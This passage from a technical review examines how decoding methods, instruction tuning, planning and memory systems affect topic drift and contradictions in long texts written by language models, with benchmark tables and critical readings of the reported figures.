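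A model may also drift because it gives too little weight to earlier text. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, trace this to training. Models learn to predict words from contexts of many different lengths using the same parameters. Most words depend mainly on what comes just before, so the rare cases where distant words matter have little influence on training. This would help explain why a model writing about whales might continue about seabirds after a single sentence that mentions them.

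Their remedy runs the same model twice at each step, once with the full text and once with only the last k tokens. It then combines the two distributions:

P_boosted(x) ∝ P_full(x)^(1 + β) / P_short(x)^β

The sign ∝ means the results must be rescaled to sum to one. A positive β raises the probability of tokens that become more likely when the distant text is included in the context. In one example, a woman introduces herself as Natasha and later has to repeat her name. With the full context, a dialogue model gives "Natasha" a probability of 1.7% after "My name is", slightly below "Alex" at 1.9%. With only the short context, "Natasha" falls to 0.0042%. Boosting with β = 0.5 raises "Natasha" from 1.7% to 20.5%, but "Alex" only from 1.9% to 2.2%.

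The information was therefore in the model, but ordinary decoding barely used it. The same was true on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of passages chosen because people can guess that word only from the whole passage. Boosting raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from 57% to 74%. The best β was about 1 for this model but only about 0.25 for the largest GPT-3, which suggests larger models need less correction.

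To test generated text, Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the first sentences of 5,000 web articles and had it write up to 200 tokens for each. They counted long-dependent tokens, which have a probability of at least 20% given the full text but below 5% given only the previous 20 tokens:

| Text | Long-dependent tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 3.28% | 23.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.62% | 13.5 |
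| Top-p with boosting, k = 64, β = 0.1 | 3.95% | 12.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 4.15% | 10.6 |
| Human | 4.03% | 13.2 |

Whitammer and colleagues argue that top-p introduces a bias towards tokens that are predictable from a short context, because text sampled at temperature 0.9 had more long-dependent tokens than top-p text. But text from full sampling had even fewer, so most of the shortage came from the model before truncation. The comparison with temperature 0.9 is also uneven, because its text was more predictable overall and a token must be fairly predictable to count as long-dependent. The boosting result is better evidence, because boosting closed most of the gap to human text while hardly changing the perplexity.

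The count is still an imperfect measure of coherence, because a text can repeat a character's name 100 tokens later while contradicting everything written about her earlier. In dialogue tests, strong boosting (a β of about 2.3) made replies more relevant but more often ungrammatical, and the pressure to stay close to the prompt led the model to invent words.

Contrastive decoding includes a similar comparison, because the amateur model receives only the last token of the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave it the whole prompt instead, readers showed little preference between the two versions, favoring the restricted one by 42% to 40%.

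### Watching for drift and reranking

A decoder can also compare the model's current predictions with its earlier ones. In *Look-back decoding for open-ended text generation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measure the KL divergence between the current next-token distribution and those at previous steps to predict when the text is about to loop or drift. Their method then removes the tokens that could cause either problem, keeping the distribution within a plausible distance of the text's history. It significantly outperformed other strong methods in document continuation and story generation, in both human and automatic evaluations.

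A limit on distance might also suppress a legitimate turn in the plot, which could cause a jump in the predictions. It could miss gradual drift, too. Once the whale report's history includes a few sentences about migration and breeding sites, a sentence about seabirds may be close enough to that history to stay within the limit.

*The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) finds that the entropy of a model's next-token distribution stays within a narrow, nearly flat band for human-like text, and that leaving the band is associated with incoherence, repetition or copying. The paper's decoder monitors entropy and keeps it within the band. This may prevent loops and gibberish, but not contradictions that arise while entropy is normal.

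Reranking judges whole continuations instead of single tokens. The program samples several continuations, and a separate model, such as RankGen (2022), scores how well each one follows from the prompt. If 30% of 256-token top-p continuations stay on their subject and the scorer always recognises them, reranking ten samples has a 97% chance of finding one that does, with no change to the sampling rule.

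Length makes this much harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a text has four such passages, each with an independent 30% chance of staying on the subject. Fewer than 1% of complete texts would succeed, and a set of ten complete texts would have only an 8% chance of including a good one. Generating ten candidates for each passage and keeping the best before continuing would raise the chance of success to 89%, but the scorer would have to compare each candidate with everything before it. The 89% also assumes that the scorer makes no mistakes, and a real one does.

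### Applying temperature to whole texts

Lookahead methods try to prefer tokens that lead to better continuations. One theoretical version applies temperature to the probability of a whole text instead of to each token. It raises the probability of every possible text y to the same power and rescales once:

P_α(y) = P(y)^(1 + α) / Z(α)

Z(α) is the sum of P(y)^(1 + α) over all possible texts. A positive α corresponds to a temperature of 1/(1 + α), which is below 1.

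Reweighting whole texts can differ greatly from applying ordinary temperature to each token. Suppose tokens A and B each have a probability of 0.5. A has one certain continuation, while B has 100 equally likely ones, so each text that begins with B has a probability of 0.005. Ordinary temperature leaves A and B equal. With α = 1, each text is weighted by the square of its probability. The text that begins with A gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, while those that begin with B get 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025 in total, so A's share rises to 99%.

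Braverman and colleagues proved that whole-text temperature can make a model's entropy match its log loss on human text, without raising that log loss. Write L for the original model's total log loss. The adjusted model's log loss is

L(α) = (1 + α) × L + log Z(α)

The slope of the adjusted model's log loss with respect to α is the average of −log P(y) over human texts minus the same average over the adjusted model's own texts. At the α with the lowest log loss, the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The adjusted model's negative log probability is (1 + α) times the original's, plus log Z(α), so its averages over human texts and over its own texts are also equal. The first of these is its log loss and the second is its entropy. This log loss can't be higher than the original model's, because α = 0 gives back the original model.

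No program can compute Z(α), because that requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Adjusting each step separately avoids the sum but, as with truncation, produces a different distribution than adjusting the probabilities of whole texts would. Gareev and colleagues prove, for a constructed example of truncation, that the KL divergence between the distributions from rescaling once and from rescaling at every step grows at least in proportion to text length.

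### Weighting tokens by future entropy

Cao and colleagues replace the impossible sum with an approximation. To sample from P_α one token at a time, a program would have to give each candidate x the weight

P(x)^(1 + α) × S(x)

where S(x) is the sum, over every continuation c of x, of P(c | x)^(1 + α). When α is zero, S(x) is 1. For small α, log S(x) is approximately −α times the entropy of everything that would follow x, its future entropy H(x). The weight becomes

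P(x)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × H(x))

Suppose two tokens are equally likely but have expected future entropies of 2 and 5 nats, and α = 0.5. The first factor is the same for both. The second factor is exp(−1) = 0.368 for one and exp(−2.5) = 0.082 for the other, so their probabilities after rescaling are 82% and 18%. Top-p, top-k and min-p would leave them at 50% each.

Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting can calibrate a model without raising its log loss. Their procedure works backwards from the end of a text. The last token has no future entropy, so the procedure only has to find the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text. For the token before it, the procedure trains a predictor of the entropy that remains after each possible choice, then uses the predictor to find the best α. It repeats this for each earlier token. No step can raise the log loss, because α = 0 is always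 an option.

The proof assumes that a learning algorithm can predict future entropy with an average error of at most δ on new text. If each α is within a tolerance ε of the optimum, measured by the slope of the log loss, then over T tokens the total gap between entropy and log loss is at most

2Tδ + Σ (1 + αₜ) ε

This is roughly 2δ per token when ε is small. Cao and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because neural networks can fit almost anything, but they note that nobody has tested how accurately a large model can predict future entropy.

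The predictor would have to be very accurate. At 2.5 nats per token, the future entropy near the start of a 1,000-token text is about 2,500 nats. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.02 nats per token would require an error below 0.01 nats, or one part in 250,000 of that entropy. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for each pair of position and vocabulary token. For 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million predictors, each trained on repeatedly sampled continuations.

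Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that calibration doesn't have to reduce diversity. In their experiments, MAUVE fell when entropy was too high or too low. However, future entropy would not detect a drift into equally predictable sentences.

### EPIC

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, turn the idea into a usable decoder called EPIC. It looks only k tokens ahead and gives each candidate the weight

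P(x) × exp(−α × Hₖ(x))

where Hₖ(x) is the expected entropy of the next k tokens after x. One α serves for the whole text. To choose it, Ahmed and Singh compare the average entropy on held-out human text with the average on the model's samples, reweighted for each trial α, and search for the value where the two match. The largest α they encountered was 0.2. If the two tokens in the earlier example had entropies of 2 and 5 nats within EPIC's horizon, that α would give them 65% and 35%.

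Running the model ahead for all 50,000 candidates at every step would still be far too slow. EPIC samples in a standard way, by adding random noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. It calculates upper and lower limits for each candidate's future entropy and discards candidates that couldn't win even in the best case. For the rest, it estimates the entropy from sampled continuations, usually two or four. Ahmed and Singh calculate that about four candidates per step need this estimate when α is 0.2 and the model's error is small.

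They prove that the best α matches an average lookahead entropy to its value on human text without raising the log loss. But the proof takes this average over contexts written by people, with the model choosing only the next token, so it doesn't guarantee a match after the model has written several hundred tokens itself, when the entropy of base models rises. In experiments on generated text, EPIC with k = 4 followed the target entropy much more closely than top-p, top-k or min-p.

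Ahmed and Singh say the method reduces both repetition and gibberish. However, any single value of α shifts token choice in only one direction. A positive α favours tokens with predictable continuations, and repetitive loops are highly predictable.

For stories and news summaries, they had ChatGPT-5 compare each method's text with text from min-p (a fraction of 0.2 at temperature 1.5). The table gives the win rates against min-p, along with accuracy on GSM8K maths problems:

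| Method | Stories | Summaries | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
| Min-p, 0.2, temperature 1.5 | – | – | 75.6% |
| Greedy decoding | – | – | 79.3% |

EPIC's stories also shared fewer word sequences with one another, at about the same rate as human stories. Its advantage in writing is modest, and the judge never compared it directly with top-p. The win rates are averages over ten rounds of judging, but every round used the same generated texts, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new texts.

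The maths results come from a random subset of the test. All the percentages fit a sample of 82 problems, which would mean EPIC solved 70, greedy decoding 65, min-p 62 and top-p 61. A lead of nine problems over top-p is encouraging but could partly be luck.

### Longer texts

Human evaluators of contrastive decoding and contrastive search saw continuations of at most 256 tokens, less than a page. Some of these methods could behave differently in a long story.

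Contrastive search penalizes each candidate token by its highest similarity to any earlier token, so the penalty can only grow as the text gets longer. Suppose a character's name has a probability of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier mention, while a new name has a probability of 0.05 and a highest similarity of 0.3. With α = 0.6, the original name scores 0.32 − 0.54 = −0.22 and the new one scores 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16, so the search picks the new name. These numbers are invented, and a word's representation varies with its context, but a coherent story has to repeat names and places, and a penalty on similarity discourages that repetition.

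Coherence boosting, by contrast, could help more as the text outside the short context grows. But if that text already contains a mistake, boosting also strengthens the mistake's influence.

A short lookahead can miss the problem. The four tokens after "colonies" may be as predictable as the four after "calves", even if only one of those words leads the text away from the whales three sentences later.

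## Instruction-tuned and deployed models writing at length

Base models' next-token predictions become less certain as their own text grows, at least under full sampling, and larger models do little better on prose. Yet current chatbots can write thousands of words that stay on subject. Further training has changed their next-token distributions, and many write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Some systems also work from an outline or check each draft. Any of these differences could improve long text without a change to top-p.

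### What tuning does to entropy

Cao and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on the same articles, stories and code as the base models. For comparison, they lowered the base models' temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. Tuning mostly had the same effect as lowering the temperature. It reduced the entropy of the text the models generated and raised their log loss on human text. In Qwen2.5, both effects were stronger in larger models, and the text from the largest tuned models had too little entropy instead of too much.

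Base models accumulate errors in long text. According to the paper, tuned models can stay coherent because tuning has some of the same effect as truncation, and it reduces variety in the same way. Tuned models' higher log loss isn't necessarily a fault in an assistant, since developers don't tune chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia articles or forum stories word for word.

For Llama 3, the gap between entropy and log loss instead grew after tuning. Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with how their code tokenized text for these models. The texts in their study also stopped at 1,024 tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about a story of several thousand words.

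Low entropy doesn't guarantee good writing. Two of the lowest-entropy excerpts from a base Qwen2.5 model are a numbered list of storm names and a clear description of an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues describe the lowest-entropy excerpts as either repetitive or copied from the training data.

### Fewer plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many options tuning leaves at each step. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

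B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. Like perplexity, B can be read as a number of equally likely options. The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The tasks included news writing, stories and exam questions.

Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of an output the difference could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. At 1.2, most steps are close to certain, so top-p has little left to cut. Over 100 tokens, though, a branching factor of 1.2 still corresponds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, equally likely continuations.

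The training stage that causes the most narrowing varies by model. In one public set of models, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, and then to 2.17 after training on people's preferences between answers. Training on example answers also accounted for the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (42%, against 21% for preference training), but preference training accounted for the larger drop in the 13-billion version (26% against 15%).

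Tuning may work partly by selecting paths that the base model already had. Yang and colleagues had a base Llama-3-70B generate text, with a small tuned model supplying the next word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. These words came mostly near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped. An opening in the style of an assistant's answer was apparently enough to lead the base model into more predictable text.

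Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell as an output got longer, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose. The difference in sampling probably explains much of the conflict. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, where some texts collapse into gibberish. Yang and colleagues cut off the tail at p = 0.9, both when they generated text and when they measured its entropy. Text can therefore drift under top-p while the model becomes more certain.

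A falling branching factor does not mean that the text makes sense either, since it fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the start of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. A model seems to settle into whatever it has already written, which would stabilise a digression as well as a good story.

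Yang and colleagues interpret another test as showing stronger commitment. They kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of a model's answers to exam questions, resampled the rest, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. This result is hard to interpret because if the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones, the complete answers do too, and average accuracy should stay the same. Something else in the set-up, such as the choice of openings, probably caused the drop.

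### How much the sampling rule still matters

If tuning leaves fewer options, the sampling rule should matter less. Yang and colleagues checked this with science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, full sampling | Largest relative drop |
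|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10% |

The two middle columns show the effect of top-p alone at temperature 1. Top-p added 8.5 points for the large base model and 1.6 for its tuned version. For the small model, tuning reduced the benefit much less, from 10 points to 7. The small tuned model also lost a larger share of its accuracy than the large base model, so tuning alone doesn't make a model insensitive to its sampler. The last model in the table, which was trained to write long reasoning, was the most stable small model.

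These are short exam answers, but the pattern is similar in long writing. Roush and colleagues ran tuned open models on a public set of writing tasks, and at temperature 1 the truncation rules all scored between 6.8 and 6.9 out of 10.

### Sampling settings in deployed services

Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on Claude Sonnet 5, or on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, because they can't change the sampling settings. They also can't tell whether the hidden reasoning and the visible answer use the same sampling rule, or confirm Aboulalaâ's statement that the rule is top-p.

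Researchers who run open models can choose and report their settings. Yang and colleagues treat a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.9 as the default for Llama models on exams. Other teams combine several rules, such as a temperature of 0.7 with k = 20 and p = 0.95. Even in this research, "top-p" often means top-p with a lower temperature, which makes the top-p cutoff stricter.

### Contradictions in stories of up to 10,000 words

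Contradictions are easier to count than drift. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave 21 models and writing systems, mostly from 2025, up to 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for 19 types of contradiction and had to support every finding with quotations. The benchmark, ConStory-Bench, reports the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over the stories. These are some of the results:

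| System | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

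GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote about a seventh as much, so it had fewer statements to contradict.

The true error rates are probably higher, because the automatic checker found only 55% of the 1,000 contradictions that the researchers planted in 200 stories in a separate test. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, but they received a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they may not have read very carefully.

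Most of the contradictions were about facts and timing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.22 errors per 10,000 words in factual details and 0.13 in the timeline and plot, but only 0.004 in narrative style. A story can therefore keep the same voice while contradicting itself about a character's age.

The number of errors rose roughly linearly with story length. It would rise faster if one contradiction made others much more likely and the story never recovered. The linear trend is only weak evidence against such a build-up, because each model chose its own story lengths and a checker can miss more errors in a longer text.

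The contradictions weren't concentrated at the end. For conflicting dates and times, the original fact came 23% of the way through on average and the contradiction at 49%. For geography, the figures were 20% and 39%. The average gap for geography was 31% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. Shifts in narrative perspective had an average gap of only 5%, so they look like local slips.

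Li, Guo and colleagues also measured two Qwen3 models' entropy at the errors. The larger model averaged 1.28 bits per token in the erroneous passages and 1.14 in the whole text, while the smaller one averaged 1.28 and 1.07. They conclude that models make wrong choices where they are uncertain, and suggest checking the text when entropy rises.

The difference is real but small, equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely options compared with 2.1 or 2.2. Errors also tend to involve names, numbers and dates, which are often hard to predict even when they are right. The study didn't compare the errors with correct passages of the same kind. A check based on entropy alone would probably flag a lot of good text.

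### Planning and memory

Early attempts to improve long stories, such as Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), expand and revise an outline in several rounds before the model writes the story from it. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) points out that an outline fixed in advance doesn't include details the model invents while writing. If the model gives a character a scar in chapter 3, for example, nothing in the outline prevents chapter 20 from contradicting it.

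Their own system, NstAgent, keeps records as it writes:

1. The model writes an outline with a description and target length for each chapter. The outline then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the outline and a list of records, but not the earlier chapters. It can search or reread those if it needs to.
3. It writes the chapter and can correct specific errors in this chapter or earlier ones.
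4. It updates the records, which cover each character's current situation, past events that may matter later, and promises to the reader that the story hasn't yet kept.

In one 100,000-word story, the final records described 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open promises in about 18,500 words.

Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method, in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 prompts at each length except the longest, which had 50. A judge model counted contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking them against the whole story. The table gives errors per 10,000 words:

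| Target length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, records | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

With summaries, the error rate rose with length, mostly between 10,000 and 20,000 words, while the rate with records stayed lower beyond 10,000 words. Only the system with records could also search, reread and correct earlier chapters, so the records may not explain the whole difference. With DeepSeek at 20,000 words, removing the records raised the rate from 8.35 to 9.40, and removing those tools instead raised it to 9.79, so both helped.

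Planning and memory don't always reduce errors. When DeepSeek wrote a 10,000-word story in a single call, without an outline, it made 9.29 errors per 10,000 words, almost the same as with an outline and summaries. Two older systems did worse. StoryWriter, which compresses the earlier text, made 11.80, and DOME, which stores facts as linked entries, made 16.77.

These rates are far higher than those in *Lost in Stories*, but they don't show that the newer models are worse, because Wan and Chen used a different judge and different instructions. When they inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements as a control, the judge flagged a quarter of them as the kind of contradiction they were testing for. It also often counted one error several times. The counts are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many mistakes a novel contains.

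The judge did find all 120 contradictions that the researchers had planted, including some whose two statements were about 100,000 words apart. But the planted contradictions were explicit and obvious, so the test doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle ones.

### What still goes wrong in a novel

The types of error show what remains. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words, again per 10,000 words:

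| Type of error | Summary | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned plot thread | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| Contradiction in characters' memories | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting numbers | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| Change in appearance | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Confused names | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Broken rule of the story's world | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Conflicting durations | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Shift in style | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change of tone | 0.00 | 0.00 |

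The figures for abandoned threads can't be read like the other rows, because the judge looked for these threads in the whole story but the calculation still divided by the length of roughly the last 10,000 words. The figures therefore mean about two abandoned threads per novel, not two per 10,000 words. The records list every open promise, but they hardly reduced abandoned threads in GPT-5.6 Luna's novels. In DeepSeek's novels, the figure fell from 1.18 to 0.85.

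None of the 19 types covers a story that changes its subject. The outline also limits such changes by telling the model what each chapter is about. The study can therefore show that contradictions and loose ends persist, but not how often these models would drift without an outline.

A general quality score can miss contradictions in a long story. DeepSeek's stories with summaries scored 8.95 out of 10 for writing quality at 10,000 words and 8.96 at 100,000, while the rate of contradictions rose by 29%. Leading models now score near the top of the scale. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged models on 96 English prompts and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 9.46, Claude Opus 4.6 9.32 and itself 9.21. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish a good story from one that is also consistent.

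### Checking and repairing each scene

Another approach is to catch an error before the next scene builds on it. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write one scene at a time. Before each scene, the program lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. If a character has lost a key, for example, the next scene can't have them unlock a door with it. The program then checks the draft against the list and asks the model to rewrite only the sentences that conflict. It adds the scene's events to its memory only after the scene passes.

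The program also looks for sentences where the model was uncertain. It uses token probabilities if a service provides them and otherwise estimates uncertainty from word variety and punctuation. High uncertainty leads to more checking but doesn't count as an error by itself.

The team tested three models on ConStory-Bench prompts at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Here are the errors per 10,000 words for stories written in one go and with ConWriter:

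| Model | 3,000 words: direct, ConWriter | 6,000 words: direct, ConWriter | 12,000 words: direct, ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.41, 0.07 | 0.33, 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07, 0.13 | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.03 |

Each setting had only 20 stories, so some of the large percentage reductions are based on very few errors. The paper reports a 79% reduction for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, but the published averages imply exactly one error in each set of 20 stories. The error rate fell only because ConWriter's error occurred in a story of about 14,000 words instead of 3,000. The result for DeepSeek at 12,000 words is more convincing because total errors fell from about 16 to 8.

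Removing any of three components made the results worse. With DeepSeek at 3,000 words, the rate rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing memory, 0.68 without the checks and 0.55 without the uncertainty signal. However, the stories in these tests were about twice as long as those from the full system, and each test again used 20 stories.

### Training on long outputs

Planning systems divide a long text into short tasks, partly because models have trouble writing a long text to a requested length. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in a single call, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target on 74% of first attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 21%.

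LongWriter (2024) trains models on long synthetic texts to increase the length of their output. In a story-writing test in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), its 8-billion-parameter version met length targets up to the test's maximum of 100k. Most other models fell short as the targets grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini did well at moderate lengths but struggled with very long ones. The test measured length and the number of sections, so it doesn't show that the longer stories were coherent.

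LongWriter-Zero uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes complete texts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated texts more likely. In principle, learning from contexts the model wrote itself could reduce exposure bias, and scoring the whole text could penalise contradictions that can't be detected from any single token's probability.

On ConStory-Bench, LongWriter-Zero wrote the longest stories in the table above, at 13,393 words on average. Its rate of 0.67 errors per 10,000 words is higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the benchmark averages the rates of individual stories, so an error in a short story counts for more. Dividing total errors by total words instead gives 0.40 for LongWriter-Zero and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark didn't include the model LongWriter-Zero was trained from, so the results can't show how much that training helped.

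### What comparisons of deployed systems can show

Research reports provide more direct evidence of drift. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined two agents that search the web and write up what they find. One used GPT-5 and the other Step-3.5-Flash, each in a different framework. GPT-5 also served as the judge. The table shows how many of each agent's 100 reports had each problem, and a report could have more than one:

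| Problem | Agent with GPT-5 | Agent with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the goal | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims without support in the sources | 25 | 80 |
| Neglected contradictions or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

"Goal drift" here includes ignoring the user's constraints or formatting instructions, so not all 51 reports went off topic. It was still the most common problem in reports from a system built on a leading 2025 model.

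The agents in the table differ in model, tuning and framework, and possibly in sampling rule. Any of these could explain the gap between GPT-5 and Step-3.5-Flash, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 itself is more prone to drift. Running both models in both frameworks would separate the effect of the model from that of the framework.

The effect of hidden reasoning is also hard to isolate. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest error rate on ConStory-Bench, but two other reasoning models did worse. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had 0.56 errors per 10,000 words, slightly more than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and Doubao-1.6-Thinking had 1.22. To measure what reasoning contributes, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it, under the same sampling rule.

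Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so an error that occurs under it can't be the result of an unlucky draw. The decline in Roush and colleagues' long stories also occurs under greedy decoding, although loops account for part of it. The shift from true claims to false ones in Spataru and colleagues' biographies occurs under greedy decoding as well.

None of the story benchmarks compares its results with greedy decoding, so the contradictions they report could include both sampling errors and model errors. Where a service locks its sampling settings, users can still request the same story many times. If most versions contain the same contradiction, it probably isn't due to an unlucky draw. A contradiction that appears only once is harder to attribute, because the sampler drew the wrong token but the model had given that token enough probability to be drawn.
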